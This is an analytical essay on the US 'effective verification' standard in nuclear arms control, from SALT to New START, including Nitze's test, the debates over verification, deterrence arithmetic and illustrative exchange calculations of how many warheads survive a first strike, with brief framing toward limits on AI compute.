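# The "effective verification" standard: militarily significant violations in US arms control and in limits on AI compute

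## What "effective verification" asks and who decides

Effective verification is the standard by which the United States has judged arms control treaties since the 1980s. States that agree to cap or give up certain weapons need some way to learn whether the others are complying. No government can see everything another one does, so a country has to decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate and how soon it must learn of the rest. Proposed limits on the computing power used to train AI systems raise the same problem, because a state can hide chips just as it can hide missiles.

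The usual wording of the standard comes from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration. In 1988 he defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a US-Soviet ban on a whole class of ground-launched missiles, before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States wanted to be sure of detecting it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Fetter (1998), a public affairs scholar at the University of Maryland, restated the test for agreements in general. The committee used Nitze's words again in *The New START Treaty* (2010) to judge a new treaty with Russia. By then "effective" verification had long replaced the "adequate" verification of the 1970s.

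### Nitze's four conditions

Nitze's sentence applies to militarily significant violations. The United States must be able to detect such a violation, do so early enough to act, and by acting take away what the violator hoped to gain. If monitoring or response falls short on any of these three requirements, the treaty fails the test.

A militarily significant violation is a breach large enough to change the military balance or threaten national security. Smaller breaches still break the treaty, but Nitze's wording does not require the United States to catch them. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports his testimony that no verification regime could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden some missiles in its territory. He argued instead that Moscow could keep a hidden force of significant size only at great cost and risk, and that the force would grow less reliable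 every year because the treaty left no way to flight-test it. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker widened the test to include patterns of marginal violations, according to *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005).

The size at which a violation becomes militarily significant depends on what both sides already have. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, gave an example from the debate over a treaty to stop the production of bomb material. China then had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, and secret material for another 30 would not have upended the strategic balance. For a country with no weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal.

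Nitze's condition holds only if warning time is at least as long as response time. Warning time is the time between detecting a violation and the moment the violator benefits from it. Response time is the time a government needs to decide on a countermeasure and carry it out. Planners worry most about breakout, a rapid move beyond a treaty's limits, whether open or secret. A state that builds extra missiles in secret and then fields them all at once may give its rival clear evidence of the violation but very little time to respond.

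The last condition is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with satellites or inspectors. When the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little, by the Foreign Relations Committee's account, beyond publicizing the evidence and preparing for possible biological attacks in a war. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes a broader objection, common among critics of arms control in the 1970s and 1980s, that Washington lacked either the forces or the political will to respond to Soviet cheating, so the treaties were not worth having however well it monitored them. Answering that objection would require a credible response to violations rather than better monitoring.

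Nitze's wording also leaves out deterrence, which the committee pointed out in 2010 is what the most effective verification achieves. A government thinking of cheating weighs the gain against the cost of concealment, the odds of exposure and the likely reply, and a treaty can strengthen all three deterrents. But outsiders can rarely observe that calculation, which is a good practical reason for a test based on detection and response.

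### Monitoring, verification and compliance judgment

People often use "verification" for the whole process of checking on a treaty, which has three parts. Monitoring means collecting information about what the other side has and does. Verification, in the narrower sense, means judging from that information whether the other side complies. A compliance judgment is the government's formal finding that a particular act is or is not a violation, along with its decision about what to do next. The line between the last two is blurry. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, for example, treats the political judgment as part of verification.

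The Foreign Relations Committee worked through a case in 2010 that shows why the distinction matters. Suppose Russia declares that a missile carries a certain number of warheads, and inspectors count more. The count is monitoring, and it may be beyond dispute, but its meaning is less clear. If Russia has declared no missile of that type with that many warheads, deliberate deceit is a reasonable conclusion. If other missiles of the same type do carry the higher number, a single mismatch could be a clerical error, and analysts would need several such findings to infer systematic cheating. Even then they might not be able to prove it, and political leaders would still have to decide whether to make the accusation.

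The information comes from two kinds of source. The first is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. The state uses them without the other side's help and would run them with or without a treaty. Treaties forbid interference with national technical means but do not define the term. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Americans usually explained this by saying that the Soviet Union would not openly accept US listening posts in third countries, while the United States would accept no definition that left them out. The lack of a definition also allowed the term to cover new technology.

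On-site inspection is a visit by one party's inspectors to the other's facilities under treaty rules. Inspectors can check things that remote sensors cannot, such as the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone, but only in limited places and at limited times. The Federation of American Scientists explains that under the INF Treaty, national technical means, such as satellites, covered every kind of treaty activity, while inspectors watched a prescribed area for a specific period. New START, signed in 2010, let inspectors visit bases for deployed missiles and bombers up to ten times a year. Within an hour of hearing which base they had chosen, the host had to stop moving treaty-limited weapons out of it. At a missile base, the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads.

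Effective verification is possible only if the treaty defines what it forbids. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped each side at 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, but it contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted, and the limit applied on a single day, December 31, 2012. Each side declared its own number. The Bush administration saw no need for more, since both countries planned the cuts anyway.

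### The treaties

Most of the evidence on how the test works in practice comes from five sets of agreements between Washington and Moscow. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces their history, and the Congressional Research Service describes their monitoring rules. In the table, an ICBM is a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers, a delivery vehicle is a long-range missile or bomber, and telemetry is the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight.

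| Treaty | Dates | What it limited | Main monitoring tools | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Signature 1972 | Interim Agreement: no new construction of ICBM launchers. Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: two missile defense sites a side, later one | National technical means; a ban on interfering with them | SALT II talks began in 1972 to replace the Interim Agreement; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
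| SALT II | Signature 1979; never in force | 2,400 delivery vehicles, falling to 2,250, with lower caps on multiple-warhead missiles | National technical means; limits on hiding telemetry; a simple exchange of numbers | Both sides agreed to observe it while the other did; the arrangement fell apart in the mid-1980s |
| INF | Signature 1987; in force 1988 | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means; data exchange; on-site inspection; a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country | Collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations |
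| START | Signature 1991; in force 1994 | 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads | All the INF tools, plus warhead inspections and exchange of telemetry | Expired December 2009 |
| New START | Signature 2010; in force 2011 | 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 deployed warheads, 800 launchers and bombers in all | National technical means; up to 18 inspections a year; a serial number for every missile and bomber; notifications | Expired in 2026 with nothing to replace it |

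Inspections on Soviet soil began only with the INF Treaty, after decades of argument. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviets thought controls without disarmament were espionage. But the Soviets were more open to monitoring than US officials liked to suggest. In one compilation of past proposals, 20 of 22 American proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring. Some American demands for inspection were also tactical. Gerard Smith, who led the SALT I delegation, wrote that President Nixon told it to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, a condition with little or no chance of acceptance.

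### Who applies the test

No single official certifies a treaty as effectively verifiable. The judgment passes through several hands, and they do not all answer the same question.

The intelligence agencies estimate how well the United States could monitor a treaty. For both START and New START, they did this in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) praised the START estimate for setting out disagreements between agencies plainly. These estimates give levels of confidence for each provision, and others decide whether low confidence on some point is tolerable.

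The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to tell Congress how well each component of an agreement can be verified, and later to report any significant loss in the country's capacity to verify it. The Secretary must assume that the other side could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its standard practices to impede verification. If a treaty does not prohibit roofs over missile sites, for example, the Secretary must assume that the other side could build them. This assumption matters most in calm periods, when it is tempting to expect the other side's present habits to continue.

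The Foreign Service Journal (2009) notes that the assistant secretary for verification and compliance prepares this document for the Secretary's signature. This was awkward in 2010, because the assistant secretary, Rose Gottemoeller, had also been the chief negotiator of New START. A year earlier, Ford had raised the same problem over the proposed treaty on bomb material. He reported a fear among hawks that the administration would declare whatever half-measures it could negotiate to be effective verification. The separate intelligence estimate is the main safeguard against such a declaration.

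The Defense Department judges military significance. In 1992 the Joint Staff, which works for the country's top military officers, told the Senate that the risk from gaps in START monitoring was low. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the judgment on New START in a letter that drew on the intelligence estimate and restated Nitze's test in similar terms. The department's role continues once a treaty is in force. A note in the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the President if there is substantial reason to believe that a foreign activity poses a significant threat and may be inconsistent with a treaty, unless the latest annual compliance report already covers the case. The President then refers the matter to the Secretary of State for an interagency review, and Congress must receive the result within 60 days.

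All of this goes to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee has formal charge of treaties, the Intelligence Committee examines monitoring, and the Armed Services Committee examines the military consequences. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. Amendments need only a simple majority, so opponents can also try to block a treaty by amending it. During the INF debate, supporters worried about "killer" amendments that would force a renegotiation. START passed by 93 to 6 (Voteview, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 533*, 1992), and New START passed by 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed. The Senate can also require the test to be repeated. For New START, the Foreign Relations Committee recommended that the President certify, before the treaty took effect and every year afterwards, that US monitoring could give timely warning of a Russian breakout.

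Because so many people are involved, politics influences the decision. SIPRI's study treats the adequacy of verification as an essentially political or subjective idea that groups with different interests will interpret differently, and it suggests that some claims of unverifiability may be a cover for opposition to any agreement. This is a fair warning about final judgments, but it applies less to the steps leading up to them, which people can debate with evidence if they take them in a sensible order.

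In 1992 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Intelligence Committee that the cheating scenarios in the START estimate would have minimal military significance, but declined to say how many secretly deployed missiles would be significant. The committee wrote that it would have preferred the Chiefs to specify types and levels of significant cheating, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios. That preference was reasonable, because without a figure nobody could check whether the scenarios fell above or below the threshold.

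An assessor starts with the size of violation that would matter, measured in missiles or warheads or, for an AI agreement, in chips. The assessor then estimates what monitoring would miss, which depends on that size because larger schemes are easier to catch. For example, the more missiles carry illegal warheads, the more likely an inspector is to pick one of them. From the likely moment of detection, the assessor works out how much warning there would be, then asks what response is available and whether it fits into that time. The final verdict can be conditional. The Foreign Relations Committee found New START effectively verifiable so long as the United States gave high priority to using the treaty's inspections and its own satellites.

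## Choosing the test: from "adequate" verification in SALT to "effective" verification

Judging whether a treaty is verifiable requires first choosing which breaches monitoring must catch. A government could insist on catching every breach, or only the breaches that matter, early enough to respond. It could also accept whatever limits its satellites can check. Americans argued for versions of all three during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US-Soviet negotiations of the 1970s. The talks produced the standard of "adequate" verification, which covered only breaches that mattered, and negotiators met it by writing limits that satellites could check.

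### Three possible standards

People who want to catch every breach, whom SIPRI calls the legalistic school, tend to treat a treaty as a contract. They see even a small violation as evidence about the other side's good faith, whatever its military value, and a state may also use small violations to test whether its rival will react. But looking for small violations requires closer monitoring and raises more false alarms. The contract analogy is also imperfect, since courts presume innocence until someone proves a breach, while many who wanted strict enforcement presumed that Moscow would cheat. SIPRI describes a more extreme group as the "metaphysical" school, with the motto "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The motto is true of any country under any treaty, so no amount of monitoring could have satisfied this group.

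A government that looks only for militarily significant violations can tolerate gaps in its information. Large schemes need factories, transport and new bases, so the most worrying violations are also the hardest to hide. But politicians then have to agree on which violations are significant and admit in public that some cheating will go undetected. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that such an admission would badly hurt a treaty's chances in Congress.

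Moscow refused to let inspectors in during the 1970s, so relying on satellites was the only way to get a treaty on long-range missiles. The risk is that the weapons satellites can count are not the ones that matter most. In *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage paper, Dewey (1987) described the resulting dilemma, in which Washington did not want to include anything it could not verify or exclude anything militarily significant.

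### What "adequate" meant

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT delegation. In 1977 Congress put "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). According to SIPRI, the House had proposed the word "effective", and the Senate preferred "adequate" because it seemed less ambiguous. The Reagan administration later revived "effective".

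Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification counted as adequate if US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed "a significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively. The State Department applied the same test in a February 1978 report to the Senate. According to the Heritage Foundation, the department conceded that some cheating might go undetected, but said the United States would discover any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance and still have time to respond, perhaps by building more weapons or leaving the pact.

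Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, gave the best-known defense of the standard at the SALT II hearings in 1979. He argued that the Soviet Union would face a "double bind" if it considered cheating. The United States would discover militarily significant cheating in time to act, while cheating small enough to stay hidden would not matter militarily and would hardly be worth the political risk.

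Brown's argument works only if the smallest violation that monitoring would reliably catch is smaller than the smallest one that would matter. Otherwise, a cheater could commit violations large enough to matter but too small to be reliably caught. Brown could plausibly say that no such violations existed when each side had thousands of warheads. In *The START Proposal*, an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, Lowenthal (1982) pointed out that deep cuts would change this, since fewer extra weapons could then upset the balance. So monitoring that was adequate for SALT could be inadequate for a treaty with deeper cuts.

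ACDA listed four things to weigh in deciding what verification was adequate: how hostile the states were, how dangerous a violation would be, how easily the United States could respond, and what political benefits the treaty offered. In 1976 it used this reasoning to defend the Biological Weapons Convention, which had almost no verification. ACDA judged the treaty worth having because biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not significantly affect the balance between nuclear powers. Given the Soviet violation of the convention, ACDA had underestimated how much a breach would matter. A test limited to significant violations depends on judging correctly which violations are significant.

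Officials also had to describe how well monitoring worked. Lowenthal notes that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested a certainty nobody could reach, and instead rated their confidence from high to very low. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) cautioned that its own ratings described uncertainty in monitoring and implied nothing about military significance. A provision's rating therefore did not show whether a gap in monitoring it would be dangerous or harmless.

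One senator disliked the word "adequately" and asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he had been adequately faithful. Brown answered that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". His joke had a serious point, because without a treaty the Soviet Union would have been free to hide as much as it liked.

### Limits that satellites could check

Chayes (2021) explains that nuclear systems at the time were large and fixed, so satellites gave an adequate approximation of what each side had in place. Photographs could show silos and submarines, but not missiles stored in sheds. SALT I limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, and left missiles and warheads uncapped. Lowenthal says this choice partly reflected what the United States could monitor, and Dewey adds that nobody could have verified a warhead count without the inspections that Moscow refused.

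These choices also became outdated quickly. According to a declassified study released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, the verification measures of 1972 and 1974 were those "deemed adequate" based largely on experience from the late 1960s.

The SS-19 missile shows how a limit can be easy to check and still fail. SALT I barred the Soviet Union from converting silos for "light" missiles to hold "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what made a missile heavy, only that neither would increase the dimensions of a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. Paul Nitze, then on the US delegation, said this allowed growth in one dimension only. Making a silo 15 percent deeper and 15 percent wider would increase its volume by 52 percent, since 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.52. The Soviets then replaced the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic meters, with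 the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100. The United States had announced that it would treat any missile above 70 cubic meters as heavy, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that figure. US intelligence detected no silo enlarged beyond the agreed percentage. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the new missile had circumvented the safeguards the United States thought it had obtained, although the State Department found no violation.

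SALT II's negotiators tried to do better by tying hidden features to visible ones. Their main problem was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), one of several warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets. Under the rule "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", every missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads counted as MIRVed. Brown testified that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that US sensors could monitor enough of them to build a record. The treaty recorded the agreed maximum number of warheads for each type, such as ten for the SS-18 and six for the SS-19. Bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles could likewise have a visibly different exterior.

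Counting rules of this kind make monitoring easier, but they can produce a wrong count of actual forces. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads and said it deployed only three. Lowenthal calculated that if a START treaty counted every missile at its tested maximum, 550 Minuteman IIIs carrying 1,650 warheads would count as 3,850. Each side would then have a reason to load its missiles fully, since the extra warheads would count against its limit whether or not it deployed them.

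The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, some of whose members had gone to Geneva to watch the talks, found that negotiators had usually given monitoring a high priority. It also found exceptions, where the two governments had left provisions vague as part of a trade or to keep their own weapons programs flexible.

### The 1979 debate

Critics of SALT II began with the SALT I record. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper reviewed incidents that the State Department had examined and mostly closed. In 1973, for example, US satellites found about 150 new silos of an unusual design. The Soviets said they were launch control centers, and Washington accepted this in 1977. Moscow was also supposed to dismantle 51 old launchers by 1976 to make room for new submarine missiles, but it admitted it was late with 41. The United States got Moscow to promise that no more missile submarines would start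 sea trials until the work was done.

The department considered these matters settled because none of the old launchers could fire a missile. Heritage argued that even minor deviations showed how far Moscow would push, and that uncorrected ones would invite more. *SALT II* (Milburn and Watman 1979), which two Ohio State University researchers wrote as testimony for a mock Senate hearing, gives the supporters' reply. They argued that the purpose of verification was to secure the treaty's benefits, not to win legal points. They considered verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation.

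Heritage was right that the record showed a Soviet habit of exploiting loopholes, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected the same under SALT II. But stricter policing of small breaches would not have helped with the SS-19, the most serious military change on Heritage's list, because that missile broke no agreed rule. The committee also noted that Soviet concealment had stopped growing when the United States pressed Moscow about it in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for compliance questions.

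Missile-test data caused more worry. American analysts used a missile's telemetry, measurements such as fuel flow, to work out how much weight it could carry. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile and, according to Milburn and Watman, treated a 5 percent difference in size or performance as enough to make a missile new. Detecting such a difference required good data, but Soviet engineers had begun to encrypt some of their telemetry. SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification. If the United States thought encryption was doing so, it could complain to the Standing Consultative Commission, which could negotiate disputes but not rule on them.

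Then the United States lost its two listening posts in Iran, which had followed Soviet tests during the early part of the flight. In *The Battle Over Verification*, a pair of opposing newspaper articles, Bennett and Kupperman (1979) disagreed sharply about the damage. Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against SALT II, wrote that the loss had virtually eliminated the ability to verify the power of Soviet boosters and the weight they could lift. Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists answered that satellites still measured the missiles before launch, and that a radar in the Aleutian Islands tracked the descending warheads closely enough for analysts to calculate the weight. U-2 aircraft flying from Turkey could help fill the gap, but Kupperman pointed out that Turkey wanted Soviet consent before letting them use its airspace.

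In April 1979, according to the New York Times, Brown said that the United States would need about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately" after losing the posts, while the Soviets would need years to complete the kind of missile development that might violate the treaty. If both estimates were right, the gap in verification would close before a cheater could benefit from it. Nitze made the same comparison of warning with response nine years later.

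Supporters had a weaker case on missiles of existing types, which needed no new tests. For new weapons, Milburn and Watman reasoned that the Soviets would have to hide development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of catching each stage, the Soviets would hide all four only about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). This assumes that the four chances are independent, but a state that hides one stage well will probably hide the others well too. If the United States always caught either all four stages or none, the chance of escape would be 50 percent. Milburn and Watman conceded that the Soviets might covertly deploy 100 missiles of existing types, which they treated as a small violation. At six warheads each, as on the SS-19, that would be 600 extra warheads.

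They also conceded that nobody could verify the range of cruise missiles. Bennett, Milburn and Watman all answered that the Soviets were too far behind in the technology to exploit this before the limits expired. This was a consistent use of the adequate standard, since a violation that the Soviets could not carry out in time posed no significant risk, though critics called it trust in Soviet good faith. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, made the general case for supporters in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (*Scientific American*, 1979), arguing that the United States had ample means of its own to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage.

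In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that, if Soviet practices did not change, the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence. It could monitor most limits on the qualities of weapons with high to moderate confidence, and a few provisions with only low confidence. Soviet concealment, some of which the treaty permitted, could lower these ratings. The committee still found that the treaty improved US monitoring of the forces it covered, because without it the Soviets could hide them freely.

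By then doubts about verification had eased in the Senate. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* reported that summer that Barry Goldwater, a leading conservative, had reviewed a 14-volume committee study and found the treaty adequately verifiable. He still intended to vote against it. After a month of hearings, Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* described a debate that had largely shifted to the arms buildup senators wanted in exchange for the treaty.

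The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, and in January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to put off considering SALT II. The Senate never voted on the treaty and so never ruled on whether it was verifiable. Concerns about verification delayed the treaty and cost it support, and Dewey later wrote that they had played a crucial role in dooming it. But the reports from the summer of 1979 suggest that these concerns were fading before the invasion.

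### What the Reagan administration changed

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" and presented this as a stricter standard. Eugene Rostow, its first ACDA director, gave two principles. First, negotiators would decide which limits were strategically significant and then design the measures needed to verify them, no longer confining themselves to matters that national technical means could detect. Second, they would seek provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely and gave timely warning of real threats.

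The definitions are easiest to compare side by side.

| | "Adequate", Nixon to Carter | "Effective", Rostow | "Effective", Nitze in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which breaches | Those that pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance | Actual threats to US security; also fewer ambiguous cases | Militarily significant ones |
| Means of detection | US intelligence | Whatever the limits require, beyond national technical means if necessary | Unspecified |
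| Timing | In time to respond effectively | In a timely manner | In time to respond effectively |
| Purpose of the response | Unspecified | Unspecified | To deny the other side the benefit |

Nitze's version treats timing and the size of the breach almost the same way as the one Brown had defended. In 1985, SIPRI called the new term "little more than a semantic and symbolic device" for breaking with earlier administrations. That fits the definitions well but understates the importance of Rostow's first principle. Under SALT, what a treaty could limit had depended on what satellites could monitor. Rostow proposed choosing the limits first, which meant asking for on-site inspection to verify limits on warheads or small mobile missiles. Dewey likewise described the change as a more stringent test that emphasized inspection.

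The Reagan administration did not, however, treat any particular inspection as essential. In August 1987, during the INF talks, it dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of missile factories and storage sites. It also cut its proposal for short-notice inspections from all facilities to a handful of declared ones. These concessions would have lowered a standard that required a fixed amount of inspection. They are easier to explain if the standard was still about significant violations and inspection was a way of meeting it. Nitze's wording did not include Rostow's goal of fewer ambiguous cases. So the rule for judging a treaty changed little, even though Americans came to expect very different measures in a treaty.

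### What follows detection

Nitze's version did add the words about denying the violator any benefit. The idea goes back to Fred Iklé, who later headed ACDA and was then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé argued that the risk of detection alone would not deter a potential violator, who would also have to fear consequences that outweighed the gain. He expanded on this in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?".

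According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé doubted that world opinion would punish a violator for long, because "memory is so short". He expected economic and political sanctions to fail without military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive. Restorative measures bring about the military situation that would have existed without the agreement. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off.

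Iklé thought restoration was a poor deterrent, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a violator gains *G* if nobody notices the violation, and the chance of detection is *p*. If the response only restores the old balance, a violator who is caught ends up where it started, so its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive unless detection is certain. If the response also imposes a loss *L*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative once *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). A chance of detection above 50 percent is therefore enough to deter if *L* equals *G*, and a chance above 25 percent is enough if *L* is three times *G*.

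Read literally, Nitze's "deny the other side the benefit" requires only restoration. This protects the United States if the response works, but it gives a cheater little reason not to try. Brown's double bind has the same weakness, since it relied on political consequences that Iklé expected to fade. Punishment also burdens the injured state, which Iklé wrote must be ready to spend more on defense and risk a sharper arms race. That is a lot to ask of a government that signed a treaty to avoid both. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had the same worry about political will over SALT II.

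### Is adequacy only a political settlement?

Political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued that adequacy is a political matter. Monitoring is adequate when the people whose consent a treaty needs agree to accept it, and technical analysis cannot decide this for them. Her early work on the subject was *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher 1990), and the test ban talks illustrate her argument. Around 1960 the United States asked for 20 on-site inspections a year of suspicious seismic events. It came down to eight and then seven, with six as an undisclosed fallback, while the Soviet Union went from none to three and stayed there. American negotiators insisted throughout that the number was a technical question, while the Soviets insisted that it was political. The steady bargaining suggests that the Soviets had a point, but SIPRI attributes much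 of the growing American flexibility on inspection to better remote sensors, so the technical explanation deserves some weight too.

After leaving office, Brown further supported Gallagher's view. Under one proposal for ending the production of bomb material, monitoring would have counted as adequate even if it missed secret production equal to 1 percent of the US stockpile each year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown said that for a president "the political problem is the real one", and he expected any president who called this adequate to end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

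Judgments of adequacy were not entirely political, because people's views on verification did not always follow their views on the treaty. Goldwater studied the evidence, found SALT II verifiable and opposed it anyway. Malcolm Toon, the outgoing ambassador to Moscow, dropped his doubts about verification and came out for the treaty. These cases show that technical evidence can change an honest judgment about monitoring, but they are weaker evidence that it can change a vote. Kupperman said that a bad agreement would still be bad if it were wholly verifiable.

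Stronger evidence against Gallagher would be a group of senators who switched their votes because of a monitoring estimate. Evidence that successive administrations with different attitudes to arms control used the same figure for a significant violation would also count against her. The Senate never voted on SALT II, so the treaty cannot provide the first kind of evidence. The treaty's supporters never offered the second, because they defended it with a definition that contained no number.

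## Deciding how large a violation would matter

Supporters of SALT II never put a number on a significant violation, and in 1992 the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to give the Senate one for START. For long-range nuclear weapons, analysts have a fairly standard way of finding one, called an exchange calculation because it models an exchange of nuclear strikes. They estimate how many of the defender's warheads would survive a first strike if the attacker had kept to the treaty, then repeat the estimate with the suspected cheating included. If the difference changes what the defender could still do in reply, the cheating is militarily significant.

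### How many warheads would survive

An analyst begins by sorting the defender's forces by how easily an attacker could destroy them. Silos do not move, so an attacker can aim at every one. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so analysts usually assume they all survive. Mobile missiles and bombers fall in between, and how many survive depends on how much warning their crews get.

The analyst also needs the chance that one warhead destroys one silo. This depends on the lethal radius *R*, the distance within which the explosion would wreck the silo, and on accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target inside which half the warheads would land. The chance of destroying the silo is then

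*p* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

A warhead whose lethal radius is about one and a half times its CEP has roughly an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it targets, before allowing for missiles that fail in flight. If the attacker sends *n* warheads at a silo, each with an independent probability *p* of destroying it, the silo survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In a hypothetical example, a defender has 400 silos, each holding a missile with one warhead, and another 600 warheads on submarines at sea. The attacker sends two warheads at each silo, 800 in all, and each has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so about 16 silos survive. Counting the submarines, the defender has about 616 warheads left.

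Now suppose the attacker has secretly built 200 more warheads and sends a third warhead at half of the silos. Each of those 200 silos has only a 0.8 percent chance of surviving, so one or two remain. The other 200 silos leave eight survivors, as before. The defender ends up with about 10 silos and 610 warheads, only about six warheads fewer than without the violation.

Without the submarines, the same cheating cuts the defender's surviving force from 16 warheads to about 10, a loss of 40 percent. A government that was counting on all 16 might have to give up some of its plans for them. How many hidden warheads are significant therefore depends on what the defender has and how well it is protected.

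The hidden warheads would add so little because the declared ones would already have destroyed most of the silos. The first 400 warheads would destroy 320 silos, and the next 400 would destroy only 64 more. A full third round of 400 would destroy about 13. An attacker may do better by improving the warheads it already has, as the last row of the table shows.

| Attack (invented numbers) | Silo warheads left | Total left with 600 at sea |
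|---|---|---|
| 800 declared warheads, 80% chance each | 16 | 616 |
| The same, plus 200 hidden warheads | about 10 | about 610 |
| 800 declared warheads, 90% chance each | 4 | 604 |

A secret gain in accuracy would hurt this defender more than 200 secret warheads, which is one reason to care about missile-test data as well as launcher counts. But all of these losses are far smaller than the loss of a single submarine with 100 warheads aboard.

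One well-known weakness of the calculation is that it assumes warheads fail independently. A fault in the guidance system could make all of them miss, and debris from one explosion can wreck the next warhead to arrive, so the real number of survivors could be higher. Another is that it leaves out the attacker's reserves. An attacker that held back its 200 hidden warheads would have 200 more to threaten with after the strike. Analysts disagree about whether that is significant, because some think the side with more warheads left would win the bargaining that followed, while others think 600 surviving warheads can deter anyone. A more accurate calculation would not settle this, since they disagree about what nuclear weapons are for.

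The Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this method for START. According to Hafemeister, a physicist then on its staff, the committee's 1992 report used an exchange model to determine how many forces would survive with and without violations. The Senate also required the President to report on how the military significance of Soviet violations of past treaties compared with that of Soviet compliance. The President's report, delivered in March 1993, was about 16 pages long, and little more than one page dealt with the comparison. For the INF Treaty, the comparison amounted to the claim, in one sentence, that the treaty's achievements had "strengthened western security". Hafemeister called the report poor scholarship. His criticism was fair, since the committee had already published the kind of analysis the report lacked.

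In 2010 the US government judged that Russian cheating on New START would have little effect on US second-strike forces, The Washington Times (2010) reported.

### What lower limits do to the tolerance

A hundred hidden warheads would have been 1.7 percent of the 6,000 that START allowed each side and 6.5 percent of the 1,550 that New START allowed.

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), written by a group critical of the treaty called the New START Working Group, argued that cheating offers more leverage as forces shrink, so verification rules should have become stricter but had instead become much looser. The group said that when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin discussed a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in the late 1990s, people on both sides of the arms control debate had assumed verification would have to be stricter.

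The group also cited Russian press claims that the Bulava, a submarine-launched missile that Moscow had declared under START as carrying six warheads, could carry ten. If that is true, Russia could hide 100 warheads by putting four extra on each of 25 missiles. This would require no new silo, missile or submarine that satellites could detect.

The percentages are rougher than they look, however. START's counting rules for bombers let each side deploy well over 6,000 warheads, and New START counted every bomber as one warhead however many it carried. A share of the limit is also a poor measure of danger. If the invented example is a quarter of its original size, the defender has 100 silos and 150 warheads at sea, and the attacker sends 200 warheads at the silos. About 154 of the defender's warheads survive. If the attacker adds the same 200 hidden warheads, each silo faces four warheads instead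 of two and almost no silos survive, but the defender still has the 150 warheads at sea. The cheating reduces the defender's surviving force by 2.5 percent, compared with 1 percent in the larger example.

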